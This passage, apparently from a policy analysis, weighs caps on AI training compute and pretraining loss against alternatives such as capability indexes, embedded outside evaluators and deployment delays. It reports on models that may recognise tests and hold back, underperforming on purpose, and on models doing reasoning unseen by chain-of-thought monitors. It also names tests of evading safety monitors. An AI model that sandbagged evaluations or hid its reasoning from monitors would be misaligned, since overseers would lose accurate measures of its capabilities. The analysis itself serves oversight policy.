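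Pachocki has the opposite worry. He expects the usual methods of checking alignment to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. One of those methods is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It fails if the model can do the relevant reasoning without writing it down. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

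If unreadable reasoning is the greater danger, a cap on loss addresses it directly, and more RL may be acceptable. But the cap could make matters worse if the greater danger is what RL teaches. The evidence for the concern about unreadable reasoning is more direct, because Wang and colleagues measured the ability in real models. The concern about RL relies on a forecast of how companies would respond to a policy that does not exist, though the forecast is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic have each already gained a lot from RL at a constant loss.

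### Alternatives to capping one input

Stein-Perlman opposes limits on individual models. He argues that companies barred from building models beyond a certain capability, but free to continue their research, would accumulate better algorithms. A rival that stole this research could use all of it at once, which would probably end the agreement. He adds that no one knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather limit AI research as a whole, preferably by capping compute, or failing that by requiring delays before deployment. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient, and would begin by stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

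A cap on total research compute would avoid some of the problems of a cap per run. Compute used for teacher models, synthetic data, failed experiments and reward models would count, so developers could not gain by splitting one project into many. But an inspector would have to see how a company uses all its chips and separate research from serving customers, which often runs on the same hardware. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a small step in this direction by proposing that companies publish how they allocate their compute, along with how much AI research AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, so figures from before an agreement would be an unreliable baseline afterwards.

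According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes replacing a single loss cap with three measures of the finished system: a capability index such as ECI, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index has a great advantage over loss because it includes the gains from RL, but it makes the scoring link the weak point. Developers now train for the tests to raise their scores. Under a cap they would benefit from lower scores, which they could get by leaving test-like material out of training or by using a poor harness during testing. A model that recognised a test might also hold back without being told to. A capability index would therefore need evaluators who try hard to get a model's best performance and can fine-tune it themselves.

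Some proposals limit what companies do with a model. Faisal describes a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for their own AI research. In late November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. It is too early to tell whether the company will make up the lost time elsewhere.

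All of these limits would be easier to enforce if evaluators from outside organisations were embedded in the company. Embedded evaluators can see the base model, training records and unreleased systems, and can notice when a developer changes its methods to avoid a rule. Anthropic plans to host several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI that works towards the same kind of evaluation.

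An early test of high-access evaluation produced a figure that no public loss or compute series could have provided. AP (2026) reports that, according to an outside analysis, Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is that analysis, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers could not check the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so even full access did not remove the uncertainty.

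The table lists the main adaptations that each cap would encourage. "Observed" means developers or researchers have already seen the effect without a cap. Developers have not yet had to respond to a binding cap on compute or loss, so every claim about how they would respond is a prediction.

| Cap | Link it strains | Likely adaptation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Compute-to-loss | Better data and pretraining methods | Observed | Most Claude models of 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan) |
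| Compute per training run | Post-training | A larger share of compute for RL | Observed | Large gains from GPT-4o to o1 for little extra compute (Epoch AI) |
| Compute per training run | Compute-to-loss | Chains of teacher and student models that each stay under the cap | Distillation observed, use as evasion predicted | Rules often leave out the teacher's compute (Epoch AI) |
| Total research compute | Compute-to-loss | Smaller experiments and more research by AI | Predicted | Disputed between Barnett and Whitfill and colleagues |
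| Pretraining loss | Post-training | Heavier RL on a base model at the limit | Gains at fixed loss observed, shift of effort predicted | Open models still improved about half as fast (Ivanov) |
| Pretraining loss | Loss-to-task | Training data that favour valuable tasks over the test text | Effect of data observed, deliberate use predicted | Controlled experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
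| Pretraining loss | None, since the reported loss itself becomes false | Deliberately poor predictions on a few tokens | Predicted | Stein-Perlman's objection and Ivanov's letter Z example |
| Capability index | Scoring | Deliberately low scores, through weak preparation or models that hold back | Predicted | Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests |
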